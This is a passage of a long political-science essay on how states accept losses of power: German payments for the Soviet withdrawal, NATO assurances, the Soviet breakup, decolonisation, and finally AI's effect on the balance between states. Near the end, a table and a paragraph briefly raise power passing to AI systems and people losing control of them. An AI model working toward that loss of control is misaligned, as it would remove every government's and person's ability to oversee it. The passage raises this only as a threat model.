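| Housing for returning troops | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Keeping Soviet troops in Germany until they left | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Transport home | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Soviet property in East Germany | 17.0–17.5 | Left to a joint commission |
| Total | About 36 | 12.0 |

The agreement also guarded against broken promises by spreading Germany's payments over 1991 to 1994, the same years in which the troops were to leave, and releasing the housing money as building progressed. Germany could stop paying if the withdrawal stopped, and Moscow could keep its remaining troops in place if the payments stopped. Moscow also received DM 2 billion of the loan immediately, in October 1990. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but Russia completed the withdrawal on 31 August 1994, four months early.

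### How much did the money buy?

A wider count of German help to the Soviet Union up to mid-1991 comes to about DM 60 billion, but only about 15.5 billion of that was grants. Another 28 billion was loans and guarantees, and 17 billion was Soviet trade debt to East Germany, with interest, that united Germany took over. The largest guarantees covered German exports and, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The Price of Bonn's Bailout of the Soviet Union* pointed out that December, also propped up bankrupt factories in the former East Germany.

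Even the grants to Moscow were a small expense for Germany. By one estimate, its public transfers to the eastern states averaged almost DM 200 billion a year from 1990 to 2003, so the grants equaled about one month of those transfers.

The best evidence that the Soviet army would have left East Germany anyway is that, early in 1990, Moscow agreed to withdraw from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991 with no comparable payment. Staying in East Germany was also becoming more expensive. After the Deutschmark replaced the East German currency in July 1990, the Soviet Union had to pay for its garrisons in hard currency. Soviet officials put the cost at the equivalent of 11 million tons of oil, up from 6 million.

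Moscow could have dragged out the talks, kept its legal rights over Germany or insisted on German neutrality, and Kohl wanted a quick settlement. The July loan probably made Gorbachev's consent easier, but the larger sums came after he had conceded Germany's NATO membership. The money seems to have done more to secure a quick settlement and an orderly departure than to cause the retreat.

Gorbachev could probably have got more by naming a price in the spring. One reason he didn't was pride. He told the Germans that people at home would see his consent as a trade for credits, and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev later said that Gorbachev would have found hard bargaining undignified. Housing for officers was a payment he could defend on television, as he did on 12 September.

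An offer of money failed when the concession looked more like a sale. In early 1991, Soviet and Japanese go-betweens prepared a deal to trade the four southernmost Kuril Islands, which the Soviet Union had seized in 1945, for Japanese aid reportedly worth more than $20 billion. Gorbachev went to Tokyo that April but left without an agreement. Germany had paid for something Moscow could hardly afford to keep, whereas the islands cost Moscow little to hold.

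### The written limits on Germany

The Soviet Union also received written security assurances in the Two Plus Four treaty, published in Britain as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991). Germany agreed to cut its armed forces from well over half a million soldiers, counting both German armies, to 370,000 within three to four years. It also renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The treaty permanently barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany, although German units assigned to NATO could move in after the Soviet withdrawal. United Germany remained free to choose its alliances.

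These written limits have lasted better than the spoken assurances. In 2024 Russia complained that a new naval headquarters in Rostock, staffed partly by officers from other NATO countries, broke the ban on foreign forces. Germany denied it, but both governments were still arguing about what the clause meant.

### What did Washington promise about NATO?

The most famous spoken assurance dates from 9 February 1990, when the American secretary of state, James Baker, met Gorbachev in the Kremlin. In the Soviet *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker*, Baker acknowledges the need for guarantees that "not an inch of NATO's present military jurisdiction" would spread eastward. He then asks whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO and without American troops, or one inside NATO with that guarantee. Gorbachev promises to think it over and adds that any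 broadening of the NATO zone is unacceptable, and Baker agrees.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990) records much the same offer and question. The redacted version lacks the exchange about broadening the zone, but Baker quoted Gorbachev's remark in a letter to Kohl the next day. In the American record, Gorbachev finds Baker's approach realistic and asks him not to press for a final answer. Gorbachev never asked for the pledge in writing, as the editors of the Soviet record point out.

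The meaning of "east" is disputed. The conversation was about Germany, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed. Mark Kramer (2009) argues that NATO membership for Eastern European countries never came up in the negotiations, and reports that Zelikow and other American officials who took part deny having given any assurance about it. Svetlana Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, reply that declassified documents show "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security", which were not confined to East Germany. A paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (2018) disputes their reading.

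In *Deal or No Deal*, Shifrinson (2016) accepts that no formal deal existed but argues that informal assurances are a normal part of diplomacy. He finds that American officials kept offering them from spring through autumn 1990, and that NATO's later enlargement violated the spirit of the talks.

Shifrinson makes the stronger case about what Soviet leaders heard, and Kramer about what they got in writing. Soviet negotiators knew how to put a demand into a treaty, since they got exact troop ceilings and a ban on foreign forces in eastern Germany. They didn't do the same for Poland or Hungary, perhaps because raising the subject would have meant admitting that their own alliance was finished. An unwritten assurance like this is the weakest form of side payment, because the officials who gave it were out of office within three years and the Clinton administration, which began NATO's enlargement,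 had made no such promise.

### Taking advantage of Soviet weakness

American officials were also less restrained in private than the assurances implied. According to Shifrinson's *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, at the start of 1990 they saw the collapse of Soviet military strength in Eastern Europe as a chance to expand American influence. If Moscow objected, they could point out that its troops were already leaving. Drawing on Shifrinson's book, Wohlforth (2020) writes in *Not Necessarily Done When You've Won* that by March they were exploring ways to extend NATO into Eastern Europe.

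Mary Sarotte, a historian of the period, reaches a similar conclusion about the payments in *Perpetuating U.S. Preeminence*. Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, described the strategy as "to bribe the Soviets out". The aim was to establish NATO as Europe's main security institution before an alternative could appear. The most likely alternative was the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of 35 states in which the Soviet Union sat as an equal. According to *Victor's Justice, American Style*, in The National Interest, Baker worried that it was the "real risk to NATO". His worry was largely unnecessary, since the CIA judged days after the June summit that Moscow had no concrete plan for a new security structure.

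Wohlforth explains that the United States was more cautious once the Soviet Union itself began to break up, because Russian power was still credible so close to home. Money and pressure both worked in Eastern Europe because Moscow could no longer hold it. Bonn could pay the Soviets to leave, and Washington could fill the space they left.

### Why Moscow let go

Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, writing around 2000, explained the Soviet withdrawal mainly by material decline. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the military took at least 15 percent of output by most Western estimates, and subsidies to allies added to the burden. The Soviet bloc was also cut off from the international production networks through which Western firms were developing new technology. Even officials with no sympathy for Gorbachev's ideas, including senior generals, accepted that the country had to cut back.

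Robert English argues that decline did not dictate the Soviet response. Gorbachev's "new thinking" held that security had to be mutual and that the Soviet Union belonged in a wider Europe. English traces these beliefs to a generation of scholars and officials who had come to know the West after Stalin's death. Another leader facing the same economy in 1985 might have chosen repression. The National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017) adds that Gorbachev's meetings with two American presidents greatly reduced both sides' sense of threat. It is hard to know how much the meetings themselves contributed, because the Soviet Union was also cutting its forces.

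Comparing Poland in 1981 and 1989 helps separate these arguments. In 1981, the old Soviet leadership privately decided against invading to suppress the independent trade union Solidarity, partly because it feared Western sanctions. Decline was thus already restraining leaders who did not share Gorbachev's "new thinking". But they pressed the Polish government to impose martial law, and it did. In 1989, Gorbachev encouraged Poland's Communists to enter a government led by Solidarity. Material pressure can explain why the Soviet Union did not invade, but it took a change of ideas for Moscow to stop pressing its allies to suppress opposition themselves.

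A third view, set out by the political scientist Kenneth Oye in the 1990s, is that nuclear weapons made the retreat safe. Stalin had wanted Eastern Europe as a buffer against another invasion, and by 1989 the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 warheads to deter one. This probably mattered, because leaders who feared another German invasion would have been unlikely to accept a united Germany in NATO. But the Soviet Union already had hundreds of long-range missiles when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, so a secure arsenal makes retreat possible but is not enough to cause it.

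### How long acceptance lasted

Russian leaders were complaining within months of the last troops leaving Germany. At a CSCE summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994, President Boris Yeltsin warned of a "cold peace" and, with Clinton present, attacked NATO's plans to expand. The National Security Archive (2021) blames the dispute on domestic politics in both countries and Clinton's attempt to enlarge NATO while also building a partnership with Russia.

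Western governments then offered Russia more side payments, this time mostly in the form of status. They avoided provocative steps on NATO before Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, created a joint NATO–Russia council and turned the G7 into the G8 to include Russia. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, followed in 2004. Russia's economy nearly doubled in size between 1998 and 2008. In August 2008 Russia fought a war with Georgia. It annexed Crimea in 2014, and the other G8 members suspended it over the annexation. In 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

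Russian leaders have described the fighting in Georgia and Ukraine as partly a response to broken assurances. Shifrinson's reading of 1990 gives that complaint some basis, and NATO declared in April 2008, four months before the war in Georgia, that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members. Other evidence fits the complaint poorly. Ukrainian law required non-alignment when Russia took Crimea. Russia also did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, although the Russian army was tied down in Ukraine.

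Russia has also not tried to put troops back into Germany, Hungary or Poland. Its wars have been in former Soviet republics, which the 1990 settlement did not cover and whose independence it had accepted in 1991 without comparable payment. Ukraine had received its own side payment. On the day of Yeltsin's outburst in Budapest, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders if it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The last warheads left in 1996, so Ukraine could not withdraw its concession when Russia seized Crimea.

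## Domestic change: the Soviet dissolution and the retreat from colonial empire

Germany paid for the departure of Soviet troops, but nobody paid Russia to let fourteen other republics leave the Soviet Union in December 1991. Russia's leaders wanted the union gone. The bargaining models in earlier sections can't represent this, because they treat each state as a single actor with one set of gains and losses. In practice a fairly small group decides whether to hold on to territory, and its members may have much more or much less to lose than the country does.

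Suppose a colony costs the ruling country's taxpayers 100 a year and earns 60, all of which goes to a group of traders, settlers and officers who pay a tenth of the taxes. The country loses 40 a year, but the group gains 60 and pays 10, so the country will stay as long as the group controls policy. It might leave if the group's income from the colony falls below 10, perhaps after the traders find they can do business just as well with an independent government, or if the other taxpayers, who pay 90 and get nothing, take over the decision.

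*The End of Empires* (Spruyt 1997) reviews the possible causes of imperial breakup, including both of these routes, and adds a change of ideas. A government that regards a territory as part of the nation doesn't weigh the advantages and disadvantages of keeping it, just as London wouldn't for Sussex. Public debate about independence is therefore already a step towards it. Spruyt also lists causes outside the ruling country, such as stronger independence movements, foreign intervention and new international norms. These are hard to separate from the domestic causes, because a stronger independence movement increases the burden that staying places on people at home.

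### How the Soviet Union broke up

Before 1990, officials in the fifteen Soviet republics owed their careers to their superiors in the Communist Party. Early that year most republics held contested elections, which made the winners answerable to local voters. Independence movements won in the Baltic republics, and Lithuania declared independence within weeks. In Russia, which had about half of the Soviet population and three-quarters of its territory, the new parliament narrowly elected Boris Yeltsin as its chairman in May. Gorbachev had removed him as Moscow's party chief in 1987. On 12 June the Russian parliament voted by 907 to 13 that Russian law took priority over Soviet law. By the end of the year the other republics had made similar claims, and many were withholding tax revenue that Moscow expected.

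Yeltsin and his allies had several reasons to want the union weakened or gone. Many Russians believed their republic was subsidising the others with cheap oil and gas. Radical economic reform was impossible while Soviet ministries ran most Russian industry. Ending the union would also remove Gorbachev from office.

Gorbachev wavered between force and negotiation. In January 1991 Soviet troops attacked the television tower in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and fourteen civilians died, but Gorbachev did not order a general crackdown. In a referendum in March, 76 percent of voters supported a renewed federation, although six republics refused to organise the vote. In June Russians elected Yeltsin president with 57 percent of the vote. Gorbachev had never faced a popular election, since the Soviet parliament had chosen him. He agreed to a much looser union treaty, which the first republics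 were to sign on 20 August.

On 19 August, eight senior officials, including the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. They sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Yeltsin, who denounced them from a tank outside the Russian parliament while crowds gathered to defend it. Some commanders hesitated or changed sides, and the KGB's special forces would not storm the building. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. On 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops.

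The plotters had wanted to save the union, but their failed coup made it collapse much faster. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia and took over Soviet ministries one after another. Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August, and more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters backed it on 1 December. Yeltsin had said he couldn't imagine a union without Ukraine. A week after the vote he met the Ukrainian and Belarusian leaders at a hunting lodge in Belarus, where they declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed and founded a loose Commonwealth of Independent States. The Russian parliament ratified the agreement on 12 December by 188 votes to 6. Eight more republics joined on 21 December, and Gorbachev resigned on the 25th.

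Russia's new leaders gave up a great deal of territory but gained personally, because they had full control of their own government for the first time. Russia also inherited the Soviet Union's embassies and its permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and its neighbours agreed that it should control the nuclear arsenal.

### Why so few officials defended the union

*The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (Solnick 1996) compares political, industrial and fiscal institutions in the two countries to explain why modest decentralisation destroyed the Soviet hierarchy, while China decentralised much further and kept its party and government intact. It concludes that the Soviet Union suffered something like a bank run by officials who might have been expected to protect the state. These officials managed factories, buildings and accounts that the state owned. When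 Gorbachev's reforms gave them more freedom, some began treating these assets as their own. Others saw that nobody stopped them, and had reason to worry that there might soon be nothing left to take.

Suppose an official who stays loyal can expect salary and perks worth 100 if the state survives, and nothing if it collapses. If he grabs the assets he manages, he gets 60 either way. He will stay loyal only while he thinks the chance of collapse is below 40 percent, and every colleague who grabs assets gives him a reason to raise his estimate. If the central government watches officials closely and punishes theft, so that grabbing is worth only 10, he will stay loyal until he thinks collapse is 90 percent likely. Solnick explains China in roughly this way. Its leaders could still monitor officials and had a reputation for disciplining them, and new forms of mixed ownership made outright theft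 less attractive.

In *Stealing the State* (1998), Solnick used archives and interviews to trace the process through the Communist Youth League, the system that assigned graduates to jobs, and military conscription. He found that the Soviet state had only weak control over its officials even before Gorbachev. The clearest case is the youth league, which in 1987 began letting 56 of its large local branches manage their own money. By 1989 each level's finances were almost completely separate. Ventures with league investment, such as the bank Menatep, became very large businesses. By March 1991 the Lithuanian and Estonian branches had closed or broken away, and the league's leader told Solnick that no republic that left could claim a share of the central investments.

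The bank-run analogy explains why the Soviet hierarchy collapsed, but not why it split into fifteen countries. Spruyt, drawing on Solnick, attributes the split to the Soviet system's division of its territory into republics with their own governments. Republican leaders who wanted to break away didn't have to build new states or persuade people to follow an unfamiliar authority. They could keep their offices and stop obeying Moscow. Lynn Tesser's 2024 book *Rethinking the End of Empire* similarly gives self-interested local elites and the great powers more weight than popular nationalism in the end of empires generally.

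In *Armageddon Averted*, the historian Stephen Kotkin credits the leaders' "principled restraint" along with "scheming self-interest" for the quiet end of the Soviet Union, which had several million troops and a huge nuclear arsenal. He thinks the economy was in deep trouble. Energy exports accounted for 80 percent of the growth in hard currency earnings between 1973 and 1985, and then the world oil price fell by 69 percent in 1986. But according to *Book Review*, in Inquiries Journal, he holds that the elite could have kept the system going for decades longer if it had chosen to. In the example above, cheaper oil lowers what the state can offer a loyal official below 100, so a smaller risk of collapse is enough to make him defect.

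Schwarz (2002), in *Armageddon Averted*, a review of Kotkin's book for The Atlantic, gives almost all the credit to the leadership's restraint. Self-interest can't explain everything, and it accounts for the actions of factory managers and republican politicians better than those of the men behind the August coup. The KGB, the army and the central ministries would lose most of their power without the union, so their chiefs had strong reason to fight for it, yet they gave up after three days. The leadership's restraint also had limits. In January 1990, Soviet troops killed more than a hundred people in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan.

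The argument from self-interest also has a timing problem, because most of the enrichment came after 1991. By the summer of 1993, managers and workers held majority stakes in two-thirds of Russia's privatised and privatising firms, and the best-connected officials and bankers made fortunes later in the decade. Officials in 1991 could only guess at this, and those who profited from the collapse did not necessarily help cause it. Solnick's evidence on the youth league is more convincing because the scramble for its assets started well before the coup.

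### Britain recalculates

European governments after 1945 did not expect to lose their colonies quickly. In *Decolonization*, Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) describe hopes for a peaceful transfer of power to "trustworthy" local leaders over several decades, but these hopes were seldom fulfilled.

Both routes in the tax example played a part in India. In 1945 British voters replaced Winston Churchill, who had fought against Indian self-government in the 1930s, with a Labour government far readier to leave. Staying had also become much less rewarding. Britain had ended the war owing India more than £1 billion, and a mutiny in the Royal Indian Navy in February 1946 cast doubt on whether Britain could still rely on Indian forces. In February 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, promised to leave by June 1948. The last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, brought the date forward to 15 August 1947.

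Britain was not yet giving up its other colonies. The historian Martin Thomas found that Britain and France sometimes withdrew from one place to concentrate on another, and sometimes went to war for the possessions they prized most (*Roundtable Review of Martin Thomas's 'Fight or Flight'*, 2015). After leaving India, Britain sent more money and officials to Africa. It also fought insurgents in Kenya and in Malaya, whose rubber and tin earned dollars. After winning the 1959 election, Harold Macmillan's Conservatives reversed course, and between 1960 and 1964 Nigeria, Tanganyika, Uganda, Kenya and several other African colonies became independent. The same party was in power before and after the reversal, so this was a case of decision-makers changing their minds.

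The last big step came in January 1968, when Harold Wilson's Labour government announced that British forces would leave Singapore, Malaysia and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. The government had been forced to devalue the pound from $2.80 to $2.40 in November 1967 and now needed deep spending cuts. Labour MPs were unlikely to accept new prescription charges and a delay in raising the school leaving age without defence cuts as well. The government went ahead even though the United States pleaded with Britain to stay and the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to help pay for the troops. The Conservatives attacked the decision in opposition but carried out most of it after winning the 1970 election.

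### France, the Netherlands and Portugal fight first

France let most of its colonies south of the Sahara go peacefully. Fourteen French-ruled territories in Africa became independent in 1960. France had allowed them elected governments from 1956, and some of their leaders, such as Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, had served as ministers in France. After independence, most of them kept a currency tied to the French franc and signed defence agreements with France, so France kept much of its influence. France treated Guinea, which chose immediate independence in 1958, more harshly. French officials left in a hurry, taking or destroying equipment.

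France fought for years in Indochina and Algeria. The war in Indochina began in 1946, and France fought it without conscripts. A month after the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954, Pierre Mendès France became prime minister with a promise to resign unless he reached a settlement by 20 July. He reached one in Geneva on the night of the deadline. The Algerian war began less than four months later. This time the army sent conscripts, and it took eight years and the fall of the Fourth Republic to end the fighting.

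Indonesian nationalists declared independence from the Netherlands in August 1945. Makkinga, in a thesis on the Dutch religious parties, describes how the two sides agreed on a path to independence at Linggadjati, disagreed over what the agreement meant, and fought through two Dutch offensives, in 1947 and 1948. Up to 100,000 Indonesians and 4,751 Dutch soldiers died, by the estimates Makkinga gives. The offensives succeeded militarily, but the United States threatened to withhold economic aid. In February 1949 the hardline Dutch minister for overseas territories resigned, and in December the Netherlands gave up the whole colony except western New Guinea. Indonesia agreed to take over 4.3 billion guilders of colonial debt, in effect a side payment from the weaker party.

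Portugal held on to its colonies longest. It was a dictatorship, under António Salazar until 1968 and then Marcelo Caetano, and from 1961 it fought independence movements in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. The wars took roughly two-fifths of the state budget. In 1973 the government also angered career officers by making promotion easier for conscripts. On 25 April 1974 a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the regime, and by November 1975 all of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

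| War | Fighting | Change at home | Time from the change to a settlement or independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 1945–49 | Hardline minister resigns | 10 months |
| Indochina | 1946–54 | New prime minister | About 1 month |
| Algeria | 1954–62 | New republic under de Gaulle | About 4 years |
| Portuguese Africa | 1961–74 | Military coup | 5 to 19 months |

In each of these wars, political change in the ruling country came before withdrawal, but the wars themselves caused most of those changes. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu brought Mendès France to power, and officers worn out by African campaigns overthrew Caetano. Colonial movements' resistance often affected policy through such domestic changes.

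### Why Britain's politics survived better

Kahler (1984), in *Decolonization in Britain and France*, studied this influence of the colonies on their rulers. He compared the two countries after 1945, looking at four ways an empire can affect politics at home: through parties and their ideologies, firms, settlers, and the state's own soldiers and administrators.

He begins with two riots. In January 1953, after insurgents in Kenya killed a European family, settlers marched on the governor's residence in Nairobi and tried to storm it. The governor, Evelyn Baring, refused to see them and sent out the settlers' own leaders to calm them. The army took no part, and the incident drew little attention in London.

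In May 1958 European settlers in Algiers stormed the seat of the colonial government because they feared that the incoming prime minister, Pierre Pflimlin, would negotiate with the Algerian nationalists. The army command joined them, and within weeks the Fourth Republic collapsed and General Charles de Gaulle was in power. Two years earlier, the Socialist prime minister Guy Mollet had gone to Algiers as a peace candidate, faced a hostile settler crowd and then escalated the war.

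For Kahler, the parties explain much of the contrast. French right-wing parties competed for the same nationalist voters, so each was afraid to look softer than the others. A summary of *Decolonization in Britain and France* lists five advantages that the British Conservatives had:

- they had moved towards the political centre well before decolonisation;
- the opponents of withdrawal within the party were divided;
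- dissenters had no other right-wing party to join;
- the leaders had strong authority over the lower ranks;
- British voters cared less than French ones about national status.

Firms influenced decolonization less than a Marxist might expect. By the 1950s neither Britain nor France depended heavily on its colonies for prosperity, and some companies resisted independence while others adapted to it. Firms lobbied, but British and French politicians judged for themselves what the empire was worth and how many votes they would lose by leaving.

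Kahler's comparison may make Britain look more skilful than it was. Kenya had about 60,000 Europeans, fewer than one person in a hundred. Algeria had around a million, or one in ten, and in French law it was part of France and had sent deputies to the parliament in Paris. Any French government would have found Algeria harder to leave than Britain found Kenya. Kahler also left out Ireland, because he studied only the period after 1945. Ireland had about a hundred seats in the British parliament, and British politics over Ireland looked much more like French politics over Algeria. In March 1914 dozens of cavalry officers at the Curragh camp near Dublin said they would accept dismissal rather than move against Ulster, where Protestants were arming to resist Irish self-government. The Conservative leader had openly encouraged Ulster's resistance.

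Ireland supports Kahler's mechanism better than it supports his contrast between the two countries. When people in a colony have votes, seats in parliament and friends in the officer corps, losing it becomes a domestic crisis. Britain's later colonies mostly lacked these links, and their absence probably did as much as the party's discipline to keep the retreat quiet.

### Who can block a withdrawal

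In *Ending Empire*, Spruyt (2005) looked for a more general rule by comparing Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and the Soviet Union, then applied the result to Israel. He argues that when power in the central government is fragmented, hardliners have more chances to veto concessions, so violent conflict becomes more likely.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose several actors must all agree before a government can withdraw, and each is 80 percent likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance of withdrawal is 80 percent with one actor, 51 percent with three, and 33 percent with five. The Fourth Republic, which had more than twenty governments in twelve years, was near the low end of this range because coalition parties could bring down a cabinet and the army in Algeria could ignore one. A British prime minister with a majority and an obedient army faced far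 fewer obstacles.

The Netherlands also fits. Dutch governments were coalitions, and a new relationship with Indonesia required changes to the constitution. Indonesian independence caused such bitter conflict that Bank (1984), in *Lijphart malgré lui*, thought Dutch politics had come close to civil war. Spruyt reports evidence that opponents of the retreat, including former prime minister Pieter Gerbrandy, considered a coup. The conflict was bitter partly because many Dutch politicians feared that without Indonesia their country's status would fall to that of Denmark.

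Algeria comes close to a test of Spruyt's argument, because France changed its institutions during the war. De Gaulle's constitution of 1958 gave the president much more power and made cabinets harder to overthrow. He proposed self-determination for Algeria in September 1959 and won 75 percent support for it in a referendum in January 1961. That April four retired generals seized Algiers, but they gave up within days. France and the Algerian rebels signed a ceasefire in March 1962. The same hardliners had toppled a weaker government in 1958, so the result supports Spruyt. The test isn't clean, because de Gaulle's personal authority changed at the same time, and he stepped up the fighting before he negotiated.

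Portugal is a harder case for the theory. A dictator faces few formal vetoes, so Salazar should have found it easier to leave Africa than any French prime minister did, but he didn't want to leave. Gorbachev inherited similarly concentrated power and used it to let Eastern Europe go. Having few veto players gives leaders more freedom to withdraw, but whether they do depends on their own aims.

### Whether democracies let go more easily

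Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting Go Without a Fight*, tested how democracy affected the likelihood of war during decolonization, using data on imperial states and their colonies from 1900 to 1994. They found that democratic imperial states were significantly less likely to go to war with a colony on its way to independence. Whether the colony was democratic made no significant difference. War was also less likely when the imperial state was in decline, but more likely when it and the colony were roughly equal in power.

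Goldsmith and He traced the democratic effect mainly to institutional limits on the executive, and found less evidence for the influence of mass politics or party competition. This seems to contradict Spruyt, who blames limits on the executive for violence. Both findings can be true because Goldsmith and He compare democracies with autocracies, while the fragmented governments in Spruyt's theory include democracies such as France. Limits on an executive also protect existing policy, so they make it harder to start a new war and harder to end an existing one when several parties must agree to the terms.

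Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, divided history into colonial, imperialist and postcolonial periods. Democracies at first seemed to fight colonial wars more often than other states, but the link disappeared with controls for other factors. After the Second World War, democracies fought such wars less often than non-democracies. Ravlo and colleagues suspected that changing European views of non-European peoples might be the reason, so this difference may come as much from the period as from elections.

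The fourteen French-ruled territories that became independent in 1960 are closer to a single piece of evidence, because one policy in Paris released nearly all of them. Counting each as a separate case makes France look like a mostly peaceful decoloniser. Few autocracies had overseas colonies after 1945, and the two main ones were Portugal and Spain, so any comparison of democracies and autocracies in those years may depend heavily on Portugal.

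### Peaceful for whom

Szostak, in *Unprecedented Development*, argues that decolonisation was often reasonably peaceful because the publics of Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands could question the empire and vote to change policy. The argument has some merit from the ruling country's side, since Britain left India without fighting a war there. But partition into India and Pakistan displaced roughly 15 million people, by Jansen and Osterhammel's figure, and hundreds of thousands died. Mountbatten's haste probably made this worse, since the new border became public only two days after independence.

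A government that leaves a colony because its own supporters are tired of the burden has little reason to stay until the new state is secure. Belgium agreed in January 1960 to leave the Congo in June, and the Congolese army mutinied within days of independence. The Portuguese officers who ended thirteen years of war in Africa left Angola to a civil war that lasted, with interruptions, until 2002. Reviewers note that Thomas's later global history, *The End of Empires and a World Remade* (2025), puts violence at the centre of decolonisation, and Jansen and Osterhammel also think the process was mostly violent.

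The Soviet breakup was far less bloody than many people had feared, but wars followed in Moldova, Georgia and Tajikistan, and Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Yeltsin, who had let Ukraine leave without using force, sent the army into Chechnya in December 1994 when it tried to leave Russia. Tens of thousands of people died. He accepted the loss of other Soviet republics but not of part of Russia, much as French leaders had long treated Algeria differently from Senegal.

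### When new people reverse the decision

Domestic change can also bring to power people who are less willing to accept loss. The plotters of 1991 tried to do this and failed. The settlers and officers of 1958 brought down a government they thought too soft, and were defeated only because de Gaulle later changed his policy. German governments in the 1920s accepted much of the settlement after the First World War, but Hitler's government repudiated it.

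Acceptance can also fade years later. In 2005 President Vladimir Putin called the Soviet collapse a geopolitical catastrophe, although Russia's elected leaders had brought it about. Those leaders had gained power and property from the dissolution, but many ordinary Russians lost their savings and pensions in the inflation that followed. Later leaders have little reason to defend a settlement that depends on the private gains of an earlier ruling group.

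### Colonies and rivals

A colony leaving an empire usually cannot threaten its former ruler. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacked because its rival would soon be strong enough to demand much more. Indonesia's independence in 1949 gave it no such power over the Netherlands itself. Dutch politicians could therefore treat independence mainly as a question of cost, pride and votes.

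A group that gains nothing from its country's primacy may still fear what a stronger rival will demand later. Consistent with this, Goldsmith and He found that colonies closer in strength to their rulers were more likely to end up at war with them. Russia didn't face this problem in 1991, because it remained far stronger than any of the republics that left and kept the nuclear weapons.

Of these withdrawals, Britain's departure from Singapore and the Gulf comes closest to giving up a world role. Voters and MPs cared more about the pound, schools and hospitals than about distant bases, and that was enough to end the commitment. But the strongest power left in both regions was the United States, which had begged Britain to stay, so the British cabinet in 1968 did not have to consider what a hostile state would do with the positions it was leaving.

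## How AI could change the relative power of states

Britain could see which country was overtaking it, but it is not yet clear which state would have to give way in a shift driven by AI. The United States has primacy and leads in AI, while China is second in AI and in GDP at market exchange rates. AI could allow China to overtake the United States, or it could put primacy out of China's reach.

### Who would have to accept what

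| Change | Who would have to accept it | What they would lose | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China overtakes the United States | The United States | First place and the main say over the rules | Britain after 1895 |
| The United States pulls far ahead | China and Russia | Any prospect of catching up, and perhaps the ability to refuse American demands | The Soviet Union after 1989 |
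| Power moves to AI firms | Governments | Control over the most important technology | The East India Company |
| Power moves to AI systems | Everyone, including the firms | Control over major decisions | None |

Organski, Allison, and MacDonald and Parent all studied states that fell in rank or faced a rival that was catching up. Most writing on AI and war concerns the opposite case, in which the strongest state becomes much stronger. If AI strengthened the United States in this way, there would be no power transition, because it would remain the strongest state. But China's share of the great powers' resources would fall, leaving it in relative decline and reliant on American promises that nobody could enforce. The bargaining model from the section on preventive war still applies, with the United States as the rising state.

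Past cases are a weaker guide here. The Soviet Union accepted inferiority, but it kept an arsenal that protected it from invasion, and its leaders hoped for partnership with the West. Germany in 1914 is a less comforting example, because its leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to resist.

Governments have dealt with powerful firms before. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company's army was larger than Britain's own, but Parliament could still pass laws governing the company, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. An AI firm's strength would come from software and expertise, which officials may find harder to inspect than an army.

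A loss of control to AI systems has no precedent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI's ability to build its successors could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In bargaining models, states divide benefits among themselves, so these models can't describe a change in which every state loses.

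### What the winner of a race would gain

AI could make a state more powerful by enlarging its economy, improving its armed forces, or speeding up AI research, which would then help with both. The effect on the state's rank depends on how much a rival gains from getting the same technology a little later.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating while neglecting risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B because it can still adopt the technology. If A is 100 and B is 80, the loser is disappointed but secure. If B is 10, both governments have strong reason to hurry, even at considerable risk. The model assumes that B is positive,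 so it leaves out the case in which the loser ends up under the winner's control.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives reasons to expect a fairly small military gap between A and B. He argues that armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 relied on a deception that would have failed if the French and British had diverted forces to the Ardennes in time. A better planner could have found the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

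Speed has limits too. In Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting, and an army that depends on advanced machines has to keep replacing the ones it loses. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger also expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks on a great power's core interests, a claim the next section examines.

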